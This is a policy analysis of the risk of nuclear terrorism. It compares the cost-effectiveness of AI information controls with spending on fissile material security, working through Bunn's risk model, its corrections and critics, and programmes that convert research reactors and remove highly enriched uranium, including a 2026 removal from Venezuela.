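# Cost-effectiveness of AI information controls compared with fissile material security spending

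## What stands between a terrorist group and a nuclear bomb?

The gravest form of nuclear terrorism is the use of a nuclear explosive by a non-state group, which has never happened. A group could in principle steal a finished weapon or receive one from a friendly government, but most specialists think terrorists would be more likely to build an improvised nuclear device, a crude bomb made from stolen nuclear material. "Dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material with ordinary explosives, involve no nuclear explosion and are a separate problem. *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2016) repeats a rough estimate from 2003 that a 10-kiloton bomb in midtown Manhattan on a working day could kill half a million people and do about $1 trillion of direct damage. Governments spend money to prevent such an attack, even though they consider it improbable, because the losses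 could be so large.

To build an improvised nuclear device, a terrorist group needs fissile material and the knowledge to turn it into a bomb. Governments try to withhold the material, and AI developers now try to withhold some of the knowledge. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, runs both the main American programmes for securing material and the government's tests of AI models for nuclear risks.

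### The stages of a plot

A group has to get through four stages, and each kind of prevention acts mainly on one of them.

| Stage | What the group must do | Prevention that acts there |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Choose a nuclear attack over easier ones | Counterterrorism, intelligence, political pressure |
| Acquiring material | Steal fissile material or buy it from a thief | Removing material, converting reactors, better guards and accounting, police work against smugglers |
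| Making a device | Find skilled people and produce something that explodes | Secrecy about weapons, watching for recruitment of experts, AI information controls |
| Delivering it | Move the device to its target unnoticed | Radiation detectors at ports and borders, intelligence |

Most terrorist groups never decide to seek a nuclear bomb. In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, published a study of nuclear proliferation. Its chapter *The Non-State Adversary* noted that no terrorist incident in the previous fifty years had killed more than 150 people, although groups already had the means to kill many more. Mass murder could alienate sympathisers, provoke a crackdown and split the organisation. The chapter also warned that a desperate or nihilistic group might reason differently, and some later did. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas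 in the Tokyo subway in 1995, and al Qaeda killed thousands on September 11, 2001.

Defences at the delivery stage are unreliable. In *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, written for Issues in Science and Technology at the start of George W. Bush's second term, Harvard nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn argued that the ingredients of a bomb would fit in a briefcase and give off only weak radiation. He thought the most effective defence was to keep material from leaving its site, because recovering it afterwards is much harder. Prevention therefore depends mostly on stopping a group at the two middle stages, acquiring material and making a device.

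### Fissile material, and why a group would have to steal it

Fissile material is material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, which in practice means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or separated plutonium. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium with 20 percent or more is HEU. Uranium with between 5 and 20 percent is high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which replaces HEU in research reactors and which developers plan to use in some new power reactors. The 20 percent line is a convention within a continuous range. *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Bunn and Wier, 2006) explains that the amount of material an explosive needs rises rapidly as enrichment falls below that line.

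Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors produce it in their fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and a chemical plant must separate it out before it can be used in a weapon.

The international convention on physical protection reserves its strictest rules for Category I material, which means at least 5 kg of uranium-235 in unirradiated highly enriched uranium (HEU) or 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) describes this as the category that could lead most directly to an improvised weapon. The thresholds are deliberately set below the 25 kg of HEU or 8 kg of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, treats as enough for one device. The US National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) put world stocks at about 1,250 tons of HEU and 550 tons of separated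 plutonium in May 2022, and counted 22 countries with at least a kilogram of either.

No terrorist group could plausibly make its own fissile material. Enrichment means separating two forms of uranium that are chemically almost identical, and plutonium separation means working with dangerously radioactive fuel. Both require industrial plants and scarce expertise. Bunn and Wier quote a 1998 US Department of Defense estimate that producing the material accounts for 90 percent of the difficulty of making a nuclear weapon. According to the same report, material production took more than 90 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs.

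These figures measure how hard it is to *produce* fissile material, a step that a thief skips. They show how much work a successful theft would save, but not how hard the theft would be. People often cite them as proof that material is the terrorists' main obstacle, which slightly overstates what they show.

A government is unlikely to give a terrorist group nuclear material, since investigators might trace it back and the victim would retaliate. The group would probably have to steal the material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. By 2005 the IAEA had documented 18 seizures of stolen HEU or plutonium that the states concerned confirmed, and Bunn and colleagues report several thefts of kilogram quantities. According to Bunn's essay, many of the more than 130 civilian research reactors then using HEU had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

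Even poorly guarded fissile material is not easy to steal. According to a chapter on nuclear alarmism from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, an armed raid would set off an immediate pursuit. Corrupting insiders is more promising, but the group would have to trust a string of greedy accomplices, any of whom could betray the plot or sell the group something useless.

### The case that material is the main barrier

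Bunn and Wier's central claim is that if a capable, well-organised group obtained enough fissile material, nobody could be confident that it would fail to make a crude bomb. They do not say that such a group exists, and they describe a nuclear attack as among the hardest missions terrorists could attempt.

Bunn and Wier mainly dispute the argument that a small terrorist group has no chance of building a bomb because Iraq spent billions and never got one. They answer that Iraq spent the money on producing material. States also want weapons that are safe, reliable and small enough for a missile or an aircraft, while a terrorist group could settle for one unreliable device that travels by truck or boat.

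They rely on official studies, above all a 1977 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which had access to the relevant classified information. It concluded that a small group with no access to secret literature "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device". It estimated that this would cost a fraction of a million dollars, excluding the fissile material. The group would need at least one person who could research and understand the technical literature in several fields and one jack-of-all-trades technician. The study also warned that the device could fail completely if it was badly designed or built, and that a careless member of the group could die making it.

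Bunn and Wier also describe two trials. In the 1960s the US government asked a few young physicists with no background in weapons to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and they succeeded. Decades later, at the request of Senator Joseph Biden, the US weapons laboratories assembled a device from parts that, apart from the nuclear material, anyone could buy legally, and brought it to a secure Senate hearing room. The trials show that secrecy about principles and control over ordinary components are weak barriers. They support the claim less than they seem to, because the physicists had doctorates, time and no police looking for them, and produced only a design on paper, while the laboratories employ some of the best bomb-makers in the world.

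Later authorities agree with the ranking. The National Academies found that acquiring enough HEU is the most difficult step in constructing an improvised device. Lackner and Kara report that specialists generally regard access to material as the main bottleneck, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, shares this view. These sources are less independent than their number suggests. The National Academies, Lackner and Kara, and Bunn and colleagues all cite the 2006 article on what a group could do with material in hand, and that article relies on a small set of government assessments, some still classified.

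### The case that making a bomb is hard as well

The political scientist John Mueller is the best-known sceptic, and the Cato chapter sets out the reasoning. A group must clear a long series of hurdles in order. It has to steal the material without being caught, assemble skilled people who will keep the secret, build a bomb that works the first time and move it to the target. A group might be able to clear any one hurdle and still have almost no chance of clearing them all. On this account, terrorist groups have shown limited interest and made even less progress because they looked into it and saw how unlikely success was.

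A more moderate version comes from Michael Levi's book *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). In *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, a review of the book, Potter credits Levi with neither exaggerating nor dismissing the danger. A plot can go wrong at many points, so imperfect defences may work well together.

Two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and Al Qaeda, are known to have seriously tried to get a nuclear bomb, and neither got far. The fullest public account of both attempts is *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), by the US research organisation RAND.

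Aum Shinrikyo had money, legal protection as a religious body in Japan and an apocalyptic creed that gave nuclear war a large role. From the early 1990s it recruited scientists and engineers. It tried and failed to buy a weapon from senior officials and scientists in Russia, then considered building its own and looked into mining uranium in Australia. It would still have had to enrich the uranium, which no such group can do. RAND attributes the failure to Russian officials' refusal to sell and to the cult leaders' decision to put their resources into chemical weapons once they understood how difficult a nuclear weapon was.

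Al Qaeda tried to buy nuclear material in Sudan in the mid-1990s and fell for scams, including one involving "red mercury", a substance that does not exist as advertised. Later, under Taliban protection in Afghanistan, it consulted Pakistani nuclear scientists. RAND judged from captured documents that the group was very interested in nuclear weapons but had made little progress on a design. Bunn and colleagues, drawing on intelligence accounts that came out later, describe a more worrying, focused programme that reported to the group's second-in-command and had reached crude tests of conventional explosives in the desert. In 2002 and 2003, after losing its Afghan base, al Qaeda tried to buy what it believed were three Russian nuclear weapons.

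The evidence on other groups is thinner. Chechen militants scouted Russian warhead storage sites. Islamic State operatives filmed the home of a senior official at a Belgian research centre that held HEU, but investigators could not confirm why. As of 2016, there was no public evidence that the group had a nuclear weapons programme.

Both sides cite this record as support. Aum and al Qaeda had no fissile material, so neither tested Bunn and Wier's conditional claim. Sceptics can fairly reply that Aum gave up partly because the technical work looked too hard, so difficulty at a later stage can end a plot before any theft takes place. Al Qaeda's encounter with red mercury blurs the division between material and knowledge. The buyers lacked the expertise to tell a real offer from a fraud, so their ignorance hindered them in acquiring material, which guards and fences are meant to prevent.

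### Where AI comes in

AI information controls are the measures developers take to limit how much help a model gives with nuclear weapons. They include refusals to answer, classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers), filtering of the model's training text, and action against the accounts of users who seek such help.

A nuclear evaluation tests whether a model meaningfully helps someone cause nuclear or radiological harm. Developers and governments use the results to judge whether controls are needed and whether they work.

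The risk from a model depends on its uplift, meaning how much using it raises a person's chance of success compared with the other sources available to that person. An alarming answer that repeats a library book gives no uplift to someone who has the book, but it might give a lot to someone who could never have found or followed the book.

In the 1977 study, the two indispensable people are a technician and someone who can search and understand technical literature in several fields. Modern AI models are good at this literature work. They therefore add little for a group that already has someone who can do it and may do more for a group without one, though that group still has to find the technician and the material.

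AI might also help earlier in a plot. In the second half of 2025, Lackner and Kara consulted security specialists and AI developers about attacks on nuclear sites. These experts thought a model would help most with choosing a target and planning, because models can digest large amounts of scattered public information. Some questioned how much of this was new, since older software can sift data too. Lackner and Kara warn that later models may bring risks of their own. Controls that cover only questions about weapons would miss help with target selection and planning.

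### Why the largest barrier may not be the best place for the next dollar

Even if Bunn and Wier are right that fissile material is the main barrier, a budget decision depends on how much protection extra spending would add, not on how much the barrier gives today. Economists call the risk reduction bought by the next dollar marginal cost-effectiveness, as opposed to the average over all past spending. A programme can have a high average because it dealt with the worst sites early, yet achieve little with further spending because the remaining sites are expensive to secure or closed for political reasons.

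Spending that removes more risk in total can remove less per dollar, as some invented figures show. Suppose another $100 million spent on securing material would lower a group's chance of getting it by 2 percent of its present level, and $1 million spent on AI controls would lower the chance of building a working device by 0.1 percent. A plot needs both steps, so the same proportional cut at either one reduces the overall risk equally. Bunn built this logic into a mathematical model in 2006. The spending on material then removes twenty times as much risk in total, while the AI controls remove five times as much per dollar. If the AI figure is really 0.01 percent, the spending on material removes more risk both in total and per dollar.

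Removing material can block a plot more completely than restricting information can. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer writing for Harvard's Belfer Center, names both materials and know-how as the weak point of a plot, but sums up prevention as "no weapons-usable materials, no bomb." Removing the last highly enriched uranium from a building ends the risk of its theft there, however skilled the thieves. When an AI model refuses to answer, a group loses one source of knowledge but can still turn to textbooks, recruits and other models.

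In his essay, Bunn called the obstacles to securing material "more political and bureaucratic than budgetary", citing disputes between the United States and Russia over liability and access that had delayed projects for years. When such a dispute is holding up a project, an extra $100 million may achieve nothing until someone senior enough takes the time to settle it.

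## How can both kinds of prevention be measured on one scale?

Removing a kilogram of uranium and refusing to answer a question both matter only as far as they lower the probability that a terrorist group explodes a nuclear bomb, so the percentage reduction from each can serve as a common scale. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) gives a formula that splits this probability into parts people can debate separately, and Bunn invites readers who disagree with the example numbers to use their own. AI information controls did not exist when the paper appeared, but the formula has a term for the stage at which they act.

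### The model, term by term

In the worked example, Bunn supposes that two groups want a nuclear bomb and have some chance of getting one. Each has a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material in a given year. Together they make an average of 0.6 attempts a year, or about one every twenty months. An attempt can take one of four routes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
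|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Purchase on the black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a government | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All routes | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

The total, 0.20, is the average chance that an attempt brings in a weapon or enough material for one. A group that has the material then has a 0.4 chance of making a device that works, and a group with a working device has a 0.7 chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in an attack is therefore:

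0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056

The printed answer of 0.056 is about one attempt in eighteen. The printed equation mistakenly shows 0.5 instead of 0.05 for supply by a government, but the answer must have been calculated with 0.05, because 0.5 would give 0.081.

In the model, the yearly chance of an attack is one minus the chance that every attempt that year fails. With 0.6 attempts a year, each with a 0.944 chance of failing, that is 1 − 0.944^0.6, or 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over ten years. Bunn estimates that an attack would cost $4 trillion, including part of the economic and political aftermath, so the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

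The model is deliberately simple. It allows each group at most one serious attempt a year, and the worked example gives every group the same chances. Bunn acknowledges that changing a model's structure usually affects the answer far more than changing its numbers, but does not try to measure that uncertainty.

### Equal percentages at different stages

Because the probabilities of the stages are multiplied together, cutting any one of them by the same proportion has the same effect. Suppose better guards lower the chance of acquiring material by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18. The chance of an attack per attempt then falls from 0.056 to 0.0504. A control on knowledge that lowered the chance of making a working device by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.36, would also reduce the chance per attempt to 0.0504. Either way, the ten-year probability drops from 29.2 to 26.7 percent.

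This is consistent with the view that material is the main barrier. In the example, acquiring material is the harder step, with a 0.20 chance of success compared with 0.40 for making the device. That difference matters if cuts are measured in percentage points. Lowering the chance of acquisition by one point, from 0.20 to 0.19, removes 5 percent of the risk, while lowering the chance of construction by one point removes only 2.5 percent. Proportional cuts already account for the difficulty of each step, so that difficulty should not be counted again.

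Material security and AI controls can then be compared by their cost per percent cut. In the previous section's invented figures, material security costs $100 million for a 2 percent cut, or $50 million per percent, and AI controls cost $1 million for a 0.1 percent cut, or $10 million per percent.

If a measure covers only part of a stage, its effect has to be scaled by that part's share of the stage's probability. Theft by outsiders accounts for 0.04 of the 0.20 in the table, so halving its chance of success lowers the whole risk by 10 percent, not 50. Halving the chance of insider theft lowers it by 22.5 percent. Likewise, a control on knowledge that hinders only groups without their own expert reduces the overall chance of construction only in proportion to how much those groups contribute to it.

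Cuts at different stages also compound. If governments halved the chance of acquisition and something else halved the chance of construction, the ten-year probability in Bunn's example would fall from 29 to 8 percent. But success at one stage leaves less to gain at another. With the original numbers, a 1 percent cut in the chance of construction lowers the ten-year probability by about 0.25 percentage points. If better security has already halved the chance of acquisition, the same cut lowers it by about 0.15 points. Each kind of prevention, whether AI controls or material security, therefore lowers the probability most when the other is weak.

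### Two policy examples and an error

Bunn uses the model to test two policies. The first is a programme of security upgrades that halves the success rate of thefts by outsiders and insiders. It lowers the success rate of black-market purchases by only 40 percent, because some stolen material may already be in circulation. Groups also make 20 percent fewer attempts because they see that their prospects are worse. The ten-year probability falls from 29 to 14 percent.

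A recalculation gives 14.1 percent, which confirms this result. Without the fall in attempts it would be 17.3 percent, so about a fifth of the benefit comes from discouraging groups from trying. Knowledge controls could also discourage groups, so a fair comparison has to include this effect for both kinds of prevention.

The other example is a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates 20 percent of the groups and reduces the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 percent. The paper reports that this would cut the ten-year probability threefold, to 9.4 percent, but the correct figure is 15.1 percent. A 40 percent cut should reduce the original chance of success from 0.056 to 0.034. The printed calculation instead starts from 0.034 and reduces it by 40 percent again, to 0.02. Bunn may have applied the cut twice, or may have mistakenly used the yearly probability of an attack, which is also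 0.034.

The printed results put counterterrorism clearly ahead of security upgrades, but correcting the error puts upgrades slightly ahead. Neither ranking should guide a budget, because Bunn chose the size of every reduction for illustration and gave no costs for them.

### Why the weakest sites matter most

Bunn assumes that a few groups make a few attempts to steal material and choose their targets. They tend to pick the sites with the weakest security, where they are also most likely to succeed, so those sites account for most of the risk. Some earlier models instead treated every site as equally likely to lose material, or assumed that risk rose in proportion to the amount stored.

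A made-up case with ten sites shows how strong the effect can be. A theft has a 2 percent chance of success at nine of the sites and a 30 percent chance at the tenth. Thieves who chose a site at random would succeed 4.8 percent of the time, while thieves who knew which site was weakest would succeed 30 percent of the time. Bringing the weak site up to the standard of the others would cut the informed thieves' success rate from 30 percent to 2 percent, but improving any of the other nine would not reduce it at all.

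A second weak site makes a programme harder to judge halfway through. Fixing only one site barely hinders well-informed thieves, who can go to the other, so most of the benefit comes when the last weak site is fixed. Real groups are less well informed and cannot operate everywhere, so each improvement probably helps somewhat.

How weak a site is depends on who might attack it. Bunn (2009), in *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, argued that guards who would be adequate in Canada might be far from adequate in Pakistan, where large armed attacks and extremist sympathisers on the staff are plausible. The essay named facilities in Russia, facilities in Pakistan and research reactors fuelled with HEU as the greatest risks at the time. An earlier doctoral thesis, *Guardians at the Gates of Hell* (Bunn, 2007), proposed ranking sites by their security, the threats they face,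 and the quantity and quality of their material.

Governments often lack the facts to rank nuclear sites by how weak their security is. As of 2009, according to Bunn, no country or institution had a full database of how well each site in the world was protected. Pakistan would not tell American experts where its nuclear sites were, and Russian law barred Russian specialists from sharing detailed assessments of the weaknesses that remained at Russian sites. A programme may therefore spend its money on the weakest sites it can reach, which may not be the weakest in the world.

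Kilograms are a poor measure of the risk from stolen fissile material. Bunn points out that a site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, because a group needs only one bomb. A programme could remove tons from a well-guarded store at a low price per kilogram and barely reduce the chance of theft, while removing a few dozen kilograms from a badly guarded laboratory could reduce it a great deal.

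Quantity still matters at some sites. At a plant that processes large amounts of material, an insider can steal a little at a time over a long period without anyone noticing. Large operations also tend to employ more people with access, any of whom might be corrupt. A site with too little material for a bomb may still be a target, because a group might rob several sites.

### How much evidence lies behind the numbers

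Bunn acknowledges that the evidence is thin. There were between three and six known attempts to acquire nuclear weapons or material in the fifteen years before 2006. If two groups were active for most of that time, each had a 10 to 20 percent chance of making an attempt in a given year. The example uses 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Using only the known attempts would lower the ten-year probability from 29 percent to between 11 and 21 percent. Bunn also grants that the 20 percent success rate for black-market purchases may be too high, because many sellers have offered worthless goods, and that groups may seek help from governments less often than the example assumes.

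A survey published in 2005 by the American senator Richard Lugar gives weak support to the 29 percent figure. The 85 security experts surveyed put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29.2 percent on average, but Bunn calls the match a coincidence. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes later writing about the survey, which shows that the median answer was only 20 percent. The question also covered attacks by governments as well as by terrorists, although 79 percent of respondents thought terrorists were the more likely attackers. The journalist Carl Bialik, quoted in the paper, suspected that arms experts lean towards high estimates because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable.

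Two decades without an attack have not settled the matter either. On Bunn's original numbers, the chance of no attack in the twenty years after 2006 was almost exactly 50 percent, so this outcome is unsurprising if the risk was as large as his example supposes, and expected if it was tiny. Governments also improved security in those years, which should have reduced the risk below his original numbers. Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and one of the best-known pessimists, made a similar point in an article for NDU Press (2018) about his 2004 book, which had called nuclear terrorism inevitable "on the current path" but preventable by affordable measures. Such a forecast is hard to refute, because if no attack happens, its author can always credit the measures.

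Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think there is too little evidence to put a number on the risk of nuclear terrorism. They start from two ways of understanding probability. The first is as a frequency, like the share of heads in many coin flips, which can't be measured here because no terrorist group has ever exploded a nuclear bomb. The second is as a degree of belief, which a well-informed person can state even about a unique event. But a sensible degree of belief has to be calibrated against comparable events, and there are only a handful of thefts and two serious groups, neither of which obtained fissile material. Downes and Hobbs therefore class nuclear terrorism as a "virtual risk", a term they take from the risk scholar John Adams and for which their standard example is an invasion by hostile aliens.

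Published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism run from one in three billion, attributed to Mueller, to more than one in two, attributed to Allison. The upper figure is probably a ten-year estimate misread as a yearly one. Bunn cites the same book by Allison among the sources for estimates of 1 to 50 percent over a decade, and an even chance over ten years is about 7 percent a year. Even with 7 percent as the upper figure, the highest estimate is about 200 million times the lowest.

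### The many-obstacles argument

The low estimates come from counting the hurdles a plot must clear. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, treats these hurdles as independent barriers. Kwok, in a University of Ottawa paper, cites a count of twenty. Mueller (2010), in *Atomic Obsession*, calls the likelihood of success "vanishingly small".

The estimate for a twenty-step plot depends heavily on the chance of success assigned to each step. If every step has a one-in-three chance, the whole plot has a chance of about one in 3.5 billion, which is close to the figure that Downes and Hobbs attribute to Mueller. At one in two it is about one in a million, and at nine in ten it is 12 percent. The 5.6 percent in Bunn's example corresponds to about 87 percent per step. Nobody has the data to distinguish 87 percent from 50 percent for most of these steps, so modest disagreements about each step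 can lead to very different estimates for the whole plot.

Treating the steps as independent also makes the plot look harder than it is. A group disciplined enough to keep one part of a project secret is more likely to keep the next part secret, and a group that fails to recruit one scientist can try another. But dividing the plot into three broad stages may leave out obstacles that a longer list would include. The many-obstacles argument is a good reason to doubt the 29 percent estimate, but it doesn't justify one as low as one in three billion.

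The same structure supports Levi's view that imperfect defences can work well together. Potter's review for the Arms Control Association explains that a defence needs to succeed at only one stage. In Bunn's example, none of the three stages stops more than 80 percent of the groups that reach it, yet together they stop more than 94 percent of attempts. Levi objects to planning for a perfect enemy. In Times Higher Education's *Fear the attacker but don't panic*, a reviewer agrees that uncontrolled worst-case analysis makes the terrorist "ten feet tall" and leads governments to fixate on whichever single measure seems to guarantee protection.

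Bunn's estimate of 0.4 for the chance of making a working device is among the hardest to check. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviews the argument that terrorists would lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from experience and that no document can fully convey. It also gives the counterargument that states have almost always succeeded in their first nuclear test, even without experienced people to help. That comparison is generous to terrorists, because those states had laboratories, large budgets and no police looking for them. If the true value were 0.04, the ten-year probability would fall from 29 to about 3 percent, but a 1 percent cut in the chance of acquisition would still be worth the same as a 1 percent cut in the chance of construction.

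### When terrorists adapt

A more serious objection to the equal-percentages result is that terrorists respond to defences. Engineers developed this kind of analysis for machines such as nuclear reactors, where installing a better pump does not change how the valves work. Downes and Hobbs cite research finding that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings but led groups to take more hostages and attempt more assassinations, which killed a similar number of people.

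Bunn's model assigns fixed shares to the four routes, so it cannot account for a group switching between them. If governments halved the success rate of theft by outsiders and did nothing else, the model would show a 10 percent cut in risk. But a group that always chose the best route would already be relying on insiders, with a success rate of 0.3, so the change would not reduce its chance of success.

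Allowing for adaptation can raise the estimated benefit of security. Bunn's package of upgrades makes both kinds of theft harder, and black-market purchases too. For a group that always takes the best route, the chance of success falls from 0.3 to 0.15, a cut of 50 percent. With fixed shares, the cut is 44.5 percent. Broad measures still work well against a group that can switch routes, but narrow ones may be worth nothing. The relevant percentage for comparing material security with AI controls is the reduction that remains after the group has tried its alternatives, whether another site or another source of knowledge. Bunn acknowledges that groups may also respond to stronger guards by recruiting more people and buying better weapons, and nobody knows how far they would go.

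Downes and Hobbs press the point further. To estimate how likely a group is to try the black market, an analyst needs to understand its whole plan, including its resources and its view of the other routes. The group's choices should therefore come out of a model, and Bunn puts them in at the start. In support they cite a 2008 report on bioterrorism by the US National Research Council, which made the same complaint about the government's own risk assessments. (They also misread one of Bunn's inputs. The 30 percent for the black market is its share of attempts, and they treat it as a yearly likelihood.)

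National Academies reports in 2006, 2011 and 2013 largely concluded that standard risk assessment methods could not capture an adversary's intent. A 2016 report on the lessons of the Fukushima nuclear accident accepted that they could include it. The 2023 National Academies review calls this a notable shift, but adds that methods have progressed slowly and that countries still have no agreed way to assess the threat of nuclear terrorism.

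Some defences also act on more than one stage. The same review describes the "terrorist's dilemma", a term from the political scientist Jacob Shapiro. Leaders must communicate with their followers to keep a project on course, but every message or meeting gives the police another chance to find them. A nuclear project would need specialists and weeks, months or years of work, so the dilemma would hinder a group while it sought material and while it built a device. Policing that lowers the chance of success by 10 percent at each of those two stages lowers the overall risk by 19 percent.

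The stages can depend on each other in other ways. Low-quality material is harder to use, so a programme that removes the best material may lower the chances of both theft and construction. Expertise also helps a buyer recognise a fraud, as al Qaeda's experience with red mercury suggests, so withholding knowledge may make acquisition a little harder. Anyone using the model should count a measure's effects at every stage.

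### Ratios, absolute probabilities and budgets

Despite their criticism, Downes and Hobbs think a model like Bunn's is useful for organising an argument and finding exactly where experts disagree. They recommend putting it to groups of experts instead of relying on one person's numbers. This use requires the model's structure but not the 29 percent figure.

The ratio between two measures' effects is also more reliable than the estimated probability of an attack. If one measure removes 2 percent of the risk and another removes 1 percent, the first removes twice as much whether the risk is large or small. The percentages are still matters of judgement, but researchers can study them without knowing how likely an attack is. They can stage mock attacks on a guarded building, or compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

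The absolute probability of an attack matters for the separate decision of whether to buy either measure at all. The table gives the value of a 1 percent cut in risk under three estimates of that probability, using Bunn's figure of $4 trillion for the cost of an attack.

| Probability of an attack | Expected loss per year | Value of a 1 percent cut, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 29 percent in ten years | $117 billion | $1.2 billion |
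| 1 percent in ten years | $4 billion | $40 million |
| 1 in 3 billion per year | $1,300 | $13 |

The invented prices from before, now treated as yearly costs, are $50 million per percent for material and $10 million for AI controls. AI controls therefore cost one-fifth as much per percent in every row. Both measures are easily worth buying in the top row, only AI controls are in the middle row, and neither is in the bottom row. A government with a fixed budget for preventing nuclear terrorism can mostly rely on the cost ratio, but one deciding how large that budget should be must also address the argument about absolute probability.

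In *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) suggest handling that argument with break-even analysis. They calculate how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself, instead of estimating how likely it is. In the invented example, material security costs $50 million a year per percent and breaks even if the chance of an attack is at least one in 800 a year. The AI controls break even at one in 4,000. An official can then judge whether the probability is plausibly above that threshold, which is easier than estimating it.

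Applying this method to American homeland security, Mueller and Stewart found that the $75 billion a year added after 2001 would be cost-effective only if it prevented about two attacks a day like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. They accept that routinely preventing a nuclear attack on a city could change the result. They argue that people who consider such an attack dangerously likely should logically favour international agreements to track nuclear material and undercover operations against those who trade in it. Both measures act on the supply of material, so on this point these two leading sceptics would spend the money at the same stage of the plot as Bunn would.

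## What has removing highly enriched uranium cost, and what has it achieved?

From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union exported research reactors to about forty countries. These reactors don't generate electricity; scientists use their neutrons to run experiments, test materials and make medical isotopes. The first exports ran on uranium enriched below 20 percent, but users wanted stronger neutron beams and longer-lasting fuel, so the suppliers switched to highly enriched uranium (HEU), usually enriched to 90 percent or more, the level typical of weapons. As a result, universities and institutes around the world came to hold material that could be used in a bomb.

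The US Department of Energy has been trying to undo this since 1978, first by changing the reactors' fuel and later by also removing the old fuel. The effort is called HEU minimization, and in Bunn's model it lowers the chance that an attempt to acquire material succeeds.

### How a reactor changes fuel

Reactor conversion means replacing HEU fuel with HALEU, in practice at 19.75 percent enrichment. The new fuel must contain at least as much uranium-235 as the old, and it also contains far more uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons. Replacing 1 kg of weapon-grade fuel therefore takes between 5.6 and 9.4 kg of HALEU, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). The fuel assemblies must stay the same size, because the cooling channels and the experiments around the core depend on the existing dimensions, so the new fuel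 has to be much denser.

If a suitable fuel is already on the market, conversion usually takes less than nine years. The owner and the government agree to consider conversion, engineers study whether it is feasible, and the owner decides whether to go ahead. Engineers then analyse the reactor's safety with the new fuel, a regulator reviews the analysis and grants a licence, and operators load the fuel once a manufacturer has produced it. If no suitable fuel exists, scientists must first develop one and qualify it, which means showing in test reactors that it holds together under intense radiation. A company must then be able to manufacture it at an acceptable price.

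The old fuel usually goes back to the country that supplied it. Technicians can also dilute HEU by blending it with uranium of much lower enrichment. A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium blended with natural uranium makes almost 5 kg of HALEU, and reversing the blending would take an enrichment plant.

Reducing the risk of theft requires both converting reactors from HEU and removing the old fuel. The University of Michigan converted its reactor in 1981, and the Department of Energy counted it as a success that year, but the used HEU fuel stayed on the site until October 1987, so for almost six years the conversion did little to reduce the risk of theft there. Removing old fuel without converting the reactor is no better, because the reactor still needs fresh HEU. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, put the HEU consumption of the 66 reactors then awaiting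 conversion at more than 800 kg a year, all of which had to be manufactured, transported and stored.

### Why removal lasts

Protecting HEU on site requires wages for guards, maintenance for alarms, and a government that stays in control. None of these is needed once the material has been removed. The National Academies list Libya as free of weapons-usable material from 2009 and Ukraine from 2012, so neither country had HEU to guard when Libya fell into civil war in 2011 or when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

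Because the benefit of a removal lasts, its cost should be spread over the years in which the material would otherwise have been at risk. A hypothetical $20 million removal, spread over twenty years, would cost $1 million a year, minus whatever the owner saved on guards. Comparing the full cost with one year of spending on AI controls would make removal look far too expensive.

A government can still reverse the policy. The Department of Energy has funded a new HEU-fuelled experiment at Idaho National Laboratory. The National Academies describe the experiment as the first new civilian use of HEU in any country for more than ten years. It will use existing stocks, and officials approved it without formally reviewing its effect on efforts to persuade other countries to give up HEU.

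### A removal from start to finish

Venezuela's only HEU was at the RV-1 research reactor, which shut down in the early 1990s. In spring 2026 a team from NNSA removed all of it, about 13.5 kg, with staff from the Venezuelan Institute for Scientific Research and the IAEA. Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026) describes how the team packed the used fuel into a shielded cask and shipped it by sea to the Savannah River Site, a government nuclear complex in South Carolina. Technicians there will process it into HALEU for American power reactors.

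The US removed all highly enriched uranium from Venezuela in less than six weeks, according to Open's *US Removes All Highly Enriched Uranium from Venezuela in Six-Week Operation*. The fuel had been awaiting removal for more than thirty years. NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said the teams had "completed in months what would have normally taken years", presumably counting the preparation.

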